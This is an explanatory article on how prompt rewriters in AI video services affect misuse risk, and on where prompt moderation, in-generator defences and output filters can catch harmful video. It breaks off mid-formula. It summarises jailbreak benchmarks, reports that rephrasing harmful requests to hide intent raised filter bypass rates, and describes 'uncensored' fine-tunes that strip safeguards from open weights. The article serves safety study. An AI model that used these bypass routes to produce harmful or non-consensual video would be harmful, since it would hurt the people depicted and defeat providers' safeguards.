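# Prompt rewriting for AI video: how it can aid misuse, and what prompt moderation and output filtering can stop

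## How prompt rewriting works and where safety checks can sit

Many AI video services use prompt rewriting, in which a language model turns a user's short request into a long, detailed prompt. A separate video generator, called the base model, then makes the video from that prompt. Developers call the language model a prompt rewriter, prompt enhancer or prompt optimizer.

Prompt rewriting is meant to improve the video, but it also means the generator works from words the user did not write. This matters to anyone trying to keep a service from producing sexual, violent or deceptive video, or video of a real person without their consent. Some people think the base model's own safety policy (filtered training data, trained-in limits, licence terms and the provider's filters) already covers this. Others want developers to make the rewriter itself safe, and still others think only checks across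 the whole service will work. They disagree largely about what happens between the request and the finished clip.

### Text-to-video generation

Most current video generators are diffusion models. Developers train one by adding random noise to a very large number of captioned clips and teaching a neural network to remove it, with the captions as a guide. To make a new clip, the generator starts from noise alone and removes it over a series of steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer those steps towards pictures that match the words. Alibaba's Wan3.0 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 now generate up to 30 seconds at a time, according to *WanPE* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rewriter for Wan3.0.

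The starting noise depends on a number called the seed. According to *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter*, a Google Cloud documentation page for its Veo generators, the seed is a whole number between 0 and 4,294,967,295, and repeating a request with the same seed and settings should produce the same video. A new seed gives a different video from the same prompt, perhaps with a different face or a different end to the action. One prompt can therefore produce a very large number of different clips, and nobody can tell from the text alone exactly what will appear on screen.

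Video generators work best with prompts that resemble their training captions, which tend to be long. In *RAPO++*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe user prompts as often short, unstructured and misaligned with training data, and argue that this mismatch limits the generators' performance.

In *VideoGen Model 1*, David Grossman and Anton Koenig (2026), who run the company VideoGen, rendered 30 prompts in three versions: as written, sorted into the generator's preferred fields, and creatively expanded. They held the seed and all settings fixed so that only the text differed. The average prompt grew from 15 words to 27 with formatting and to 237 with expansion. Two automated judges found that expanded prompts produced video closer to the original request than formatted ones did, by 0.97 and 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, while picture quality hardly changed. This was a small test by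 a vendor of its own product, with a single seed, so the result may not hold up.

### One request, followed through

Call the user's request x, the rewritten prompt y and the video v. Zhu and colleagues write the pipeline as:

$$x \sim p_u, \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x), \qquad v \sim G_\phi(\cdot \mid y)$$

Here p_u is the distribution of requests that users send, π_θ is the rewriter and G_φ is the generator. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The rewriter can return a different prompt y each time someone submits the same request x, and the generator can return a different video v for the same y. In a text-only service, x affects the video only through y. The generator therefore never receives what the rewriter leaves out, and it cannot distinguish the rewriter's additions from what the user asked for.

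Zhu and colleagues also define a rewrite y as valid if it meets every requirement in x without omission, alteration or contradiction. Among the valid rewrites, the ideal rewriter favours those that read most like captions of real video. The definition allows the rewriter to add anything compatible with the request.

The Chinese company MiniMax publishes an example for its own rewriter, H3-Context-IR. The original 32-word request is for a five-second space-opera teaser in which a female captain stands alone at a huge window while the last fleet jumps away and the bridge shakes. The rewritten prompt is about 300 words long. It describes the captain as slender and in her late forties, with short silver hair, sharp cheekbones and a navy uniform with silver epaulets. It adds consoles that glow cyan on the bridge and a purple nebula outside. The camera pushes in slowly on her back, then cuts at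 2.8 seconds to a shaking close-up of her profile, where her shoulders tense as the flash hits. The prompt also adds engine noises, electronic beeps, a deafening bass boom and an orchestral score that ends on a single cello note.

The user specified the woman, the window, the fleet, the flash and the shaking, and the rewriter invented the face. This is harmless here, but it shows that the rewriter will fill in a person's appearance when a request leaves it open.

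MiniMax's rewriter also accepts up to nine reference images, three videos and three audio clips alongside the text. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats such references as a standard part of the task, in which the rewriter should carry each image's subject, scene or style into the prompt. A user can therefore introduce a real person's face or voice without describing it in text.

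Unusually, MiniMax returns the rewritten prompt as a separate step, so a customer can read it before generating anything. Zhu and colleagues note that the rewriters of Kling 3.0, HappyHorse 1.1 and the Seedance models are inside the same interface as the generator. Google turns rewriting on by default for Veo 2 and returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words. Outside researchers often have only the original prompt and the video to study, and have to guess at the rewritten prompt.

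### How developers build a rewriter

The simplest method is to instruct a general-purpose language model to rewrite the prompt, as Grossman and Koenig do with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. If a request names a real product, brand, place, event or landmark, the model may first run up to two web searches and condense the results into a few facts about appearance and sound. It then writes the prompt under standing instructions to keep the user's dialogue word for word, invent no dialogue, and add no real brands that the user did not request. Software checks the form of the result, such as shot numbers, timestamps and a 320-word limit, but fidelity to the user's meaning depends only on the instructions.

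Developers can also show the model examples. In the first stage of RAPO++, a language model receives examples of phrases merged into prompts, then adds phrases from a database of training captions to the user's prompt. For instance, "a woman representing a funeral" becomes a woman in a black suit.

Other developers train a rewriter on preferences. They collect two or more rewrites of the same request, have people or a scoring model pick the best one, and adjust the rewriter to make that one more likely. Prompt-A-Video and VPO both do this after first training the rewriter on example rewrites. VPO's preferences include harmlessness.

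WanPE, which appeared in September 2026, learns to rewrite prompts from captions of real video. Developers usually create training pairs by having a language model expand requests. Zhu and colleagues object that these expansions resemble a language model's prose more than the captions used to train the video generator, so they started with captions and worked back to requests. They cut publicly available or licensed footage into clips of up to 30 seconds and filtered them for technical validity, visual quality and motion, which left about 1.05 million clips. A captioning model described each clip shot by shot, with timestamps. GPT-5.4 then reconstructed a request that a user might have typed to get that clip, matching the tone of five examples from a pool of 2,000 human-written requests. Fine-tuning on these pairs taught the rewriter to turn requests into captions.

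A rewriter with only this training strays from the request. An automated grader scored the largest version 75.5 out of 100 for keeping to what the user asked. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning called Semantic-Consistency GRPO. The rewriter produces a group of candidates for each of roughly 15,000 requests, and another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, scores each candidate for omissions, alterations, mixed-up speakers and events out of order. Training then shifts the rewriter towards the candidates that score above their group's average. The grader's score rose to 97.6, and film professionals preferred the resulting videos to those made from raw requests.

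As Zhu and colleagues describe them, neither stage accounts for harm. The filters assess the quality of the footage and the reward measures fidelity to the request, so a rewriter with a perfect reward would pass a harmful request to the generator as faithfully as a harmless one. The underlying Qwen3.5 model may still refuse some requests because of its earlier training, but this reward does nothing to preserve those refusals. The benchmark by Shao and colleagues also omits safety from its 24 criteria for grading rewriters, which range from the integrity of dialogue to the specificity of camera design.

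The last family of rewriters revises the prompt based on the generated video. *VISTA* (Long, Wan and colleagues, 2025) first splits the request into timed scenes, each with nine properties, including characters, actions, dialogue, camera and sounds. The system generates a batch of videos, and a model that takes video as input compares them in pairs until one remains. For each of the winner's visual, audio and contextual aspects, an ordinary judge gives an assessment, an adversarial judge looks for flaws, and a third judge reconciles the two. Another model uses these critiques to rewrite the prompt, and the cycle repeats. The default criteria for the critique include visual and audio safety, but the default criteria for choosing the winner do not. Whoever runs the system can change both lists.

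Song, Pfister and Song (2026), in *VQQA*, use a lighter loop. One model poses questions about the video, another answers them with scores, and a third repairs the prompt where the scores are low:

$$p_{t+1} = \mathrm{VLM}(p_t, R_t)$$

where p_t is the prompt at round t, R_t is the critique and VLM is a vision-language model, one that takes in both pictures and text. Song and colleagues warn of "semantic drift", in which a run of small repairs carries the prompt away from what the user wanted. Their remedy is to score every candidate video against the original request and return the best match.

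Rewriting loops increase the amount of material a safety check would have to cover. VISTA samples about 28 new videos per round over five rounds, so one request can produce about 140 clips, and the user never receives nearly all of them. The final prompt may also differ considerably from the first rewrite. RAPO++ trains its rewriter on the prompts its loop produces, so the loop's effect lasts beyond the session.

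### The harms at issue

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *T2VSafetyBench*, compiled 4,400 test prompts for measuring how often text-to-video models produce unsafe video. They studied the usage policies of AI companies, surveyed dozens of safety practitioners and settled on 12 categories:

- pornography and borderline pornography
- violence, gore and disturbing content
- public figures, meaning unauthorised use of a celebrity's likeness
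- discrimination and political sensitivity
- illegal activities
- misinformation and falsehoods
- copyright and trademark infringement
- temporal risk

Temporal risk is specific to video. Each frame looks harmless, but the sequence breaks the rules, for instance through an action that only makes sense in motion or words that appear one after another. A check that examines each frame separately cannot detect this.

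More than half of the prompts (2,325) come from real users of video generators. GPT-4 wrote another 1,230, and the rest derive from known attacks on image generators. To score a video, Miao and colleagues took one frame per second and had GPT-4 judge the frames together. Its judgments agreed well with those of human reviewers in most categories (correlations above 0.8). The generators they tested are long out of date, but one observation remains relevant. Weaker generators sometimes scored as safer because they misinterpreted harmful prompts. Miao and colleagues expected this protection to fade as models improved. A rewriter that spells out what a vague prompt leaves implicit might also weaken it.

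The public-figures category is too narrow to cover everyone a video might identify. Identifying content is video from which viewers can recognise a particular real person, famous or not, by face, voice, name or context. A clip that shows no face can still identify someone through a name badge, a familiar voice, or a known house on a known street. Miao and colleagues' frame-by-frame method cannot detect a cloned voice, because still frames have no sound. Identifying content is not always harmful, since people may consent to it, so a check has to establish both whether the person is identifiable and whether they gave permission.

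### Where a check can sit

Prompt moderation is the checking of text and uploads before generation. Output filtering is the checking of the video, its frames or its sound before or while the user sees it. A service that combines safeguards at several points, so that one can catch what another misses, has a layered defence. The possible points are these:

| Point | Material available to the check | Still unknown at that point |
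|---|---|---|
| Request (x) | The user's own words | What the rewriter will add |
| Uploads | Images, video or sound from the user | What the generator will do with them |
| Rewritten prompt (y) | The text the generator will receive | What a given seed will produce |
| Inside the generator | The encoded prompt, or a partly formed video | How the clip will end |
| Finished video (v) | Frames, sound and on-screen text | Who will share it, and with what claim |
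| After sharing | User reports, provenance marks, patterns of use | How far copies have already spread |

*SANA-Streaming* (2026), a paper on real-time video editing, sketches a design, not yet evaluated, with checks before, during and after generation. A classifier screens prompts and other inputs. The service rejects clear violations. It can send ambiguous requests to a stricter policy or a human reviewer, or rewrite them into a safe form, so rewriting can also be a safeguard. It can switch off generation for high-risk categories. After generation, another classifier examines frames from the beginning, middle and end of the clip.

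OpenAI deployed a comparable arrangement for Sora 2. Classifiers examined prompts, output frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the generated scenes, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). At launch, the company restricted uploads of photorealistic people, accepted no video uploads and did not support text-to-video of public figures. It later allowed users to upload photos of real people, under stricter checks, if they attested that they had the subjects' consent, according to its page about safety in Sora. Once videos were shared, the company relied on in-app reporting, human review, a visible moving watermark and embedded metadata that records a video's origin.

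Safety checks need to examine uploads and text together. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) consists of 392 pairs, each with a text prompt and a starting frame, on the reasoning that the two can combine to produce harm.

Checks inside the generator are more experimental. *SafeGuider* (2025), a system for image generators, uses a small classifier to assign a safety score to the text encoder's output instead of the words. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) covers video that viewers watch while the generator is still producing it. Some of its 997 unsafe test streams become harmful only after a harmless opening, so checking only the first second is not enough.

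### Why checking x and checking y are different acts

A check on x examines what the user asked for, while a check on y examines what the generator is about to make. Either prompt can break the rules when the other does not. Suppose a user asks for a tense hospital drama and the rewriter adds a close-up of an open wound. A check on x correctly passes the request, so only a check on y or on the video can catch the problem. Because the user did nothing wrong, the system should rewrite x again. Refusing would be over-refusal, which means blocking a request that the rules allow.

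If x is plainly abusive and the rewriter softens it, the video may be harmless, but a service that checks only y misses the evidence of attempted misuse. The rewriter may also remove the one word a text filter would catch while keeping the scene that word described.

The two checks also differ in scope. Refusing x blocks every rewrite of it. But the rewriter draws y at random, so approving one y covers only that text, and each new attempt needs its own check, as does each round of a loop such as VISTA's. Length probably matters too, since a classifier tuned on 15-word requests may perform differently on a 300-word screenplay full of shadows, screams and flashes of light, though developers would have to measure the difference.

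OpenAI says its still-image service checks at both stages. The service refuses some requests early on, then a separate monitor examines all the text and images that reach the image generator, followed by the finished picture. For Sora 2, OpenAI lists "input prompts" among the material its classifiers examine, but does not say whether those are the user's words, the rewritten ones or both.

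## The view that the base model's safety policy is enough

The argument for relying on the base model's safety policy is that if a video generator is safe, it should matter little who wrote its prompt. This is quite persuasive for a company that runs its own generator.

### What a rewriter cannot add

A rewriter outputs only text. The generator makes the video, and if it cannot render something, a longer prompt will not change that. A user with enough skill and patience could also have typed anything the rewriter writes. Let R be the set of prompts the rewriter might write, T the set of all prompts anyone could type, and S(y) the set of videos the generator can make from prompt y. Since R is part of T,

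$$\bigcup_{y \in R} S(y) \;\subseteq\; \bigcup_{y \in T} S(y)$$

Every video that someone can get with the rewriter is also available without it. If a developer has made the generator safe for all prompts, a rewriter therefore adds no further risk.

The necessary skill is also easy to acquire. MiniMax kept its rewriter, H3-Context-IR, closed when it released the weights of its H3 generator. People who run H3 on their own computers can still prepare prompts with MiniMax's published guides, according to The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*. H3's community forum also has a homemade substitute, *MiniMax H3 Prompt Enhancer, powered by a fine-tuned 350M-parameter model*, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. If a rewriter is this easy to replace, restricting one company's version does little to hinder a determined user.

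Researchers who improve generators by other means have made a similar argument about their own work. Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *TPD*, address a common failure in which a generator holds a clip's opening scene and never shows the event that should follow, such as a wave washing away a sandcastle. Their method strengthens the signal for the later event while the generator removes noise, without changing the model's weights. Their ethics statement describes the risk as "inherited from the underlying model rather than enlarged by our correction". It adds that the model's existing protections, such as content filtering and usage policies, still apply and are still necessary. They also note that the method cannot produce outcomes that the generator considers extremely improbable. It worked least well when an intact object had to break.

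*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tunes a video generator using feedback from a vision-language model. That model answers questions about how well each video matches its prompt, how well it obeys physics and how good it looks, but none about harm. According to the paper's broader impacts statement, the method adds no safeguards of its own and can make misleading video easier to produce. The paper recommends releasing fine-tuned models under the base model's licence and usage policy, with content filters and watermarks where possible.

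Neither paper is about prompt rewriting, but the reasoning applies to it at least as well. Kang and Zwicker change the sampling and *Diffusion-DRF* changes the weights, while a rewriter leaves both unchanged.

However, the argument only covers which videos are possible. It leaves out how often they appear. Let h(y) be the chance, across seeds, that prompt y produces a harmful video. For a request x that goes through a rewriter π_θ, the chance of harm is

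$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, h(y)$$

The rewriter cannot change the generator's chance of producing a harmful video from a given prompt, but it determines which prompts the generator receives. Suppose that chance is 5% for a request as typed and 20% for a typical expansion of it. Users would then get harmful videos four times as often, even though the rewriter hasn't made any new video possible.

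Kang and Zwicker's results show that a generator can be capable of producing an event and still often leave it out. They used 400 harmless prompts, each with an event that should occur partway through the clip. An automated judge found the event missing from about half of the clips without their correction and from about 32% with it. The correction would presumably also make an assault appear more often if the prompt described one.

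A skilled user could write the same prompts without the rewriter, but most users would not, and their lack of skill may have been preventing some harm.

### Four things the policy can mean

People who rely on the base model's safety policy may mean any of four safeguards by it. Each is affected differently when someone downloads the weights or another company hosts the model.

A developer can filter sexual footage or clips of celebrities, for example, out of the training data so that the generator never learns to render them well. The effect is in the model's weights, so it remains when the model runs on a home computer or another company's servers. Training footage leaves traces in a generator's output. In *VMDT*, a benchmark of trustworthiness for video models, Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that one generator sometimes reproduced watermarks from copyrighted training clips, although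 the models they tested memorised little overall.

Fine-tuning can restore abilities that the developer removed from a model. According to The Decoder, H3's open weights let users train it further on their own footage and characters. In MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!*, a public thread about the H3 licence, one commenter said they had made an "uncensored finetune" of LTX-2.3, another company's generator, and asked about doing the same with H3. Such work may also carry over to later versions. Most of the small add-on files that people trained for LTX-2.3 run unchanged on its successor, Lightricks' *LTX-2.5*, according to the model card.

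Some limits built into the generator are in its weights, for instance when a developer trains a finished model to stop rendering a concept. Like the effects of data filtering, these limits remain when the model is copied, but further training can undo them. Other limits are extra code that intervenes while the generator is working. This code protects people only if the operator chooses to install it, and anyone with the weights can run the model without it.

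A model's licence still applies after the model is downloaded, including to a company that hosts it, but the licence does not prevent misuse by itself. Kang and Zwicker report that two of the generators they used, Mochi 1 and CogVideoX, have Apache 2.0 licences, which permit use, modification and redistribution without restriction. HunyuanVideo's licence, which they also list, applies only in certain territories. If a base model has an Apache 2.0 licence, following the advice to release a fine-tuned version under the same licence adds no limit on harmful use.

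**The hosted service's filters** stay on the provider's servers. MiniMax gives this as the reason it offers H3 worldwide through its API (the interface through which other software uses its service) but restricts the open weights in some regions. On its own servers, the company can enforce content controls, copyright measures and protections against misuse involving minors. It finds compliance much harder to ensure once users can modify and deploy the model themselves. Another company that hosts the model has to build its own filters.

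The same model can therefore be safe on a company's website but not on a user's computer. When someone runs downloaded weights, safety depends mostly on how well the limits inside the generator work.

### How well limits inside the generator work

In *SafeCA*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that works while the generator is turning noise into video. The defence acts on cross-attention, the mechanism through which the prompt influences the video. At each step, the generator calculates how much weight each part of the video should give to each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt.

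Liang and colleagues first compared 128 harmless prompts with 128 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get past a model's safeguards. They recorded attention at 20 steps and in 28 layers. The attention patterns of the two groups diverged as generation went on, and the difference was largest in the deeper layers. This suggested that a defence could use attention patterns to detect a jailbreak prompt before the video was finished.

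SafeCA therefore begins with a reference. It runs harmless prompts through the generator and records the mean and variance of the attention features at the most informative points, which were 16 layers during the first 60 steps. It also sets a threshold τ at a high percentile, such as the 85th, of the deviations that harmless prompts themselves produce. When a new prompt arrives, SafeCA compares each token's attention a with the reference mean μ and variance:

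$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}} + \epsilon}, \qquad g = e^{-\gamma \max(0,\; z - \tau)}$$

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and γ, which Liang and colleagues set to 0.7, controls how strongly the method reduces a token's influence on the video. The factor g scales that influence. A token within the threshold keeps its full influence, while one that exceeds it by 2 retains e^(−1.4), or about 25%. Like g, two further adjustments work without changing the model's weights. One caps unusually concentrated attention, and the other moves the overall pattern closer to that of harmless prompts.

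SafeCA dampens whatever looks unusual next to the harmless reference, without using a definition of harm. If that reference is built from short captions, SafeCA might misjudge rewritten prompts, as a text classifier tuned on short requests might. A developer could fix this by building the reference from rewritten prompts. That should take little work, since about 64 harmless prompts were enough for stable results.

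Liang and colleagues tested SafeCA on 280 jailbreak prompts from T2VSafetyBench, the test set by Miao and colleagues. They compared it with a keyword filter and three published defences. SAFREE steers the encoded prompt away from unsafe concepts, VideoEraser is designed to erase particular concepts during generation, and T2VShield rewrites the prompt and then checks the video. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced unsafe video and, in the last column, the time each defence added.

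| Defence | Main test | Open-Sora | CogVideo | CogVideo, human reviewers | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.29 | 52.32 | 62.14 | 60.41 | – |
| Keyword filter | 45.36 | 50.12 | 49.29 | 53.62 | 0.02 s |
| VideoEraser | 43.25 | 41.56 | 31.14 | 29.11 | 672.7 s |
| SAFREE | 39.64 | 38.15 | 36.51 | 32.16 | 545.1 s |
| T2VShield | 29.73 | 29.53 | 34.29 | 39.17 | 17.1 s |
| SafeCA | 23.93 | 23.41 | 27.56 | 33.41 | 0.1 s |

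SafeCA cut the unsafe rate by more than half compared with no defence, and added almost no time. The reduction of "about 20%" in the paper's abstract is relative to T2VShield. The automated scores make the ranking look more certain than it is, because human reviewers found fewer unsafe CogVideo clips with VideoEraser and SAFREE than with SafeCA. Pornography and violence remained the most persistent problems, but some prompts about public figures also got through.

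The defence also changes harmless videos. Clips made with SafeCA scored 0.34 for structural similarity to the clips the generator would otherwise have made, where 1 means identical frames. They still matched their prompts fairly well, so users would often get a different but acceptable video, though anyone trying to reproduce an earlier clip from its seed would notice the difference.

About a quarter of the prompts in the main test still produced unsafe video. Attackers wrote these prompts, so the rate for ordinary requests should be much lower. Even so, such limits hardly seem enough on their own, and anyone who runs the open weights can choose not to install SafeCA.

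Liang and colleagues designed their defence to work inside the generator. Outsiders cannot access the internals of commercial generators, so for these the defence uses the same attention signals to identify risky words and then rewrites the prompt.

### What happened when researchers tested whole models

Potter and colleagues tested seven text-to-video models as supplied by their developers, without extra defences. Four had open weights and three were hosted. The test used 780 harmful prompts in 13 risk categories. Some prompts asked for the harmful content directly, while others placed it in a more complex context to make the request look harmless.

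The researchers recorded the bypass rate, which is the share of prompts that the model or service did not refuse. They also recorded the harmful-output rate, which is how often GPT-4o judged the result harmful from ten frames of each clip. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 86% of the time. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Generator | Access | Direct: not refused | Direct: harmful | Rephrased: not refused | Rephrased: harmful |
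|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | Open | 100 | 34 | 100 | 14 |
| CogVideoX-5B | Open | 100 | 45 | 100 | 26 |
| OpenSora 1.2 | Open | 100 | 46 | 100 | 21 |
| Vchitect-2.0 | Open | 100 | 46 | 100 | 19 |
| Luma | Hosted | 58 | 19 | 92 | 14 |
| Pika | Hosted | 95 | 52 | 100 | 28 |
| Nova Reel | Hosted | 19 | 8 | 54 | 11 |

The open models let every prompt through because they had no mechanism for refusal or filtering, so an operator would have to add one. Between a third and a half of the direct prompts resulted in harmful video, whatever the developers may have removed from the training data.

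Hosting helped only where the host had put in effective filters. Nova Reel, a hosted model from Amazon, refused about four in five direct prompts. (Two of the paper's authors work at Amazon.) Pika, which is also hosted, refused one in twenty and produced harmful video more often than any of the open models.

Rephrased prompts got past the filters much more often. Nova Reel's bypass rate nearly tripled, and Luma's rose from 58% to 92%. Yet harmful output fell for every model except Nova Reel, where it rose slightly. Potter and colleagues attribute the fall to the generators, which were often not capable enough to render the harm in a more complicated prompt.

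The size of this effect is clearer among the prompts that the filters let through. Assuming that both rates count all prompts, about 42% of the direct prompts Nova Reel accepted produced harmful video, compared with about 20% of the rephrased ones. For Luma, the figures are 33% and 15%. The rephrased prompts got past the filters more easily, but those that did produced harmful video only about half as often as the direct prompts that were accepted.

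This protection may not last if it comes from the generators' limited ability, as another part of the same benchmark suggests. Potter and colleagues also measured how accurately each generator rendered the details of harmless prompts. Five of the seven accepted at least 95% of the direct harmful prompts, so filters hardly affected their results. Of those five, VideoCrafter2 was the least accurate (36%) and produced harmful video least often, while Pika was the most accurate (63%) and produced it most often. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern matches Miao and colleagues' observation that weak generators can be mistaken for safe ones.

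The benchmark is limited as evidence about rewriting because Potter and colleagues rephrased prompts to hide harmful intent, while an ordinary rewriter adds detail to whatever the user asked for. The hosted services may also have rewritten prompts internally, and there is no way to separate that effect from the results. The tests do show that a base model's safety policy can be very weak even before a rewriter is added.

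### When different parties run the rewriter and the generator

Relying on a single policy is easiest when one company runs everything. MiniMax runs both H3-Context-IR and H3 in its own app and API, so it can check the user's request, the uploads, the rewritten prompt and the video. Its model card says H3 generates up to 15 seconds of video with stereo sound at up to 2K resolution. But according to The Decoder, the rewriter and the 2K module remain closed, so people who run the open weights locally in ComfyUI, a popular program for running such models, get at most 768p and no built-in help with prompts.

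What MiniMax can check depends on how the user prepares the prompt. Because MiniMax returns rewritten prompts as a separate step, a user could pay for the rewriting and then generate the video at home. MiniMax could check the request and the rewritten text but would never receive the video. If the user instead uses the community's small rewriter or writes the prompt by hand, MiniMax receives nothing to check.

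The components of LTX-2.5 are even easier to separate. The prompt enhancer is optional, and the LTX documentation suggests turning it off to keep one's exact wording. Lightricks supplies the generator's parts as separate files, including the main network, the text encoder and the video decoder. None of the components listed in the model card is a safety filter, although Lightricks warns there that the model may generate inappropriate or offensive content. Users must agree to share their contact information before downloading the weights. This might help trace misuse but does not prevent it.

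Other companies can also host the model. The cloud company fal offers LTX-2.5 with its prompt enhancer, as described in fal's *LTX 2.5*. In that case, fal rather than Lightricks would be the natural party to check prompts and videos. A rewriter may also serve other companies' generators, as WanPE does, so its developer cannot assume that any particular generator's protections will be in place.

When one company rewrites prompts and another generates the video, each has only part of the information that a safety check needs. The company that hosts the generator may never receive the original request, so it cannot tell whether to refuse the user or ask for another rewrite. Each company might reasonably assume that the other is doing the checking.

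The published terms only partly settle who is responsible. MiniMax requires a formal licence to use H3's weights in the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US, and will grant one to applicants who commit to "robust compliance controls and guardrails" in line with local law. The thread does not list particular checks or mention rewritten prompts. It is also somewhat unclear how closely anyone examines the applications. MiniMax says it reviews each deployment, but in the same thread someone apparently on its staff told a user that applying would give access automatically. Another commenter pointed out that nothing stops people in the excluded countries from downloading the weights.

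Safety is only one reason for these terms. MiniMax links the restriction to unsettled regulation of likenesses, copyright and content safety, and in the US also to its litigation with Hollywood studios. The Decoder reports that another term limits commercial use to companies with less than $20 million in revenue, a limit with no obvious connection to misuse.

The terms summarised in Lightricks's model card are also largely commercial. Use is free under the community licence, but passing on a fine-tuned version may require a paid one. The definitions in the LTX-2 licence are broader, counting reputational damage as a harm and including large language models in the licensed material alongside the video generators. The licence could therefore in principle bind whoever runs the rewriter too, unlike a policy limited to the generator, but it may be hard to enforce against someone working at home.

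### The best reply

People who favour relying on the base model can accept most of these findings and still have a good case. The open generators in VMDT accepted every harmful prompt, and a safe rewriter would not have helped. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can switch the rewriter off, replace it or type the prompt directly, so safeguards in the rewriter are easier to remove than safeguards in the weights. On a hosted service, the provider can check the rewritten prompt and the finished video, whoever wrote the prompt. Money spent on the generator and its filters protects against prompts from every source, including those that never pass through a particular rewriter.

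This reply is strongest if its supporters add two requirements to the policy. First, developers would have to measure how often their generators produce harmful video from prompts as long and detailed as a rewriter's, because a low rate on short requests is weak evidence about h(y) for the prompts the generator actually receives. Neither Potter and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues set out to test this with an ordinary rewriter. Second, the policy would have to name who checks the prompt and the video whenever another company hosts the model or supplies the rewriter.

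With those additions, the view is defensible for hosted services, though the policy then covers much more than the base model. For downloaded weights, the reply is essentially that a safer rewriter would do no better, which is probably right but leaves those generators as open to misuse as before.

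## The view that the rewriter itself should be made safe

On a service that rewrites by default, nearly every request goes through the rewriter. People who want developers to make it safe usually argue that it could turn a vague request into a scene with injuries or nudity, so the user may get a harmful video without having asked for one. They usually also argue that the rewriter is a convenient place to remove harmful details before the service spends anything on generating video.

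A safer base model lowers h(y), the chance that a given prompt y produces a harmful video. A safer rewriter doesn't change h(y), but it makes prompts with a high h(y) less likely to reach the generator.

Some developers of image generators already treat the rewriter this way. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper on one such generator, says that a rewriter can clean up unsafe requests, providing "an interpretable first line of content moderation". The paper also says that a good rewriter translates the user's intent and should never do worse than leaving the prompt alone. A rewriter fails this standard if it adds unsafe detail to a harmless request, and arguably also if it removes something the user was entitled to ask for.

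### POSI, the forerunner for still images

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Prompt Optimizer for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, built a rewriter called POSI that turns unsafe image prompts into safe ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo first produced clean versions of 3,390 unsafe prompts, and a small language model learned from the pairs. Wu and colleagues then trained it further by generating images from its rewrites and scoring them. For a request x and a rewrite y, the reward was

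$$R(x, y) = S_{\text{tox}}(y) + S_{\text{align}}(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is high when a classifier rates the images as inoffensive. The second rises as the images match the rewritten prompt more closely, but it is capped because rewarding very close matches made the rewriter less safe. The third penalises the rewriter π_φ for moving too far from π_SFT, the model from the first stage.

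On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of inappropriate images fell from 49% to 24% for 300 unsafe prompts in six categories, and from 72% to 26% for 30 prompts especially likely to produce such images. After the first stage alone, the share for the 300 prompts was still 38%, so most of the improvement came from scoring actual images. Wu and colleagues had also used one of the evaluation classifiers in training, so they repeated the evaluation with a different one and found similar falls.

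The alignment term compares the images with the rewritten prompt y rather than the user's prompt x, so a rewrite can depart from the user's request without lowering its alignment score, as long as the images match the new wording. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that safety and fidelity to the original text are "inherently conflicting".

Their opening example also shows that "safe" can be defined narrowly. The request names a well-known actress and a painting whose style leads the generator to produce an unsafe image. POSI's rewrite leads to an acceptable image but still names the actress. A rewriter can therefore meet this standard and still produce content that identifies a real person.

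### How VPO works

Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *VPO*, applied a similar approach to video. They based it on three principles:

- Harmless: the rewritten prompt should contain no harmful content, such as bloodshed.
- Accurate: it should match the user's request, except where safety requires a change.
- Helpful: it should be detailed enough to produce a good video.

The exception in the second principle decides in advance that safety takes priority over the user's wording.

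Cheng and colleagues took their training requests from VidProM, a collection of more than a million real prompts for video generators. They filtered it for quality and removed prompts that were too similar. An automatic classifier had marked some of the prompts as unsafe, but it made mistakes, so they had a language model check those labels. This left about 18,000 general requests and 2,000 safety-related ones, and they used half of the total in each of two training stages.

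In the first stage, GPT-4o drafted a prompt of about 100 words for each request. Its instructions, printed in the supplement to *VPO*, tell it to modify anything pornographic, violent, illegal, disturbing or otherwise sensitive so that the result is harmless. GPT-4o then criticised each draft, looking for harmful content, missing details and vague description, and repaired the drafts it found fault with. Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, learned to reproduce the final drafts by minimising

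$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

Here s is the final draft, N is its length in tokens, and s_i is its i-th token. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the next token, given the request and the draft so far.

The second stage trains the rewriter on pairs of prompts in which one is preferred to the other. The model from the first stage writes four prompts for each request, and two kinds of feedback determine the pairs. For text feedback, GPT-4o criticises each prompt again. If it finds a fault, it writes a repaired version, which is paired with the original and marked as preferred. For video feedback, prompts that pass the text check go to the video generator, CogVideoX. VisionReward, a model trained to predict which videos people prefer, scores the results. If the scores of two prompts differ by more than 0.5, they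 form a pair with the higher-scoring one preferred.

Both kinds of pair go into the same loss, known as direct preference optimisation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(p_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(p_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

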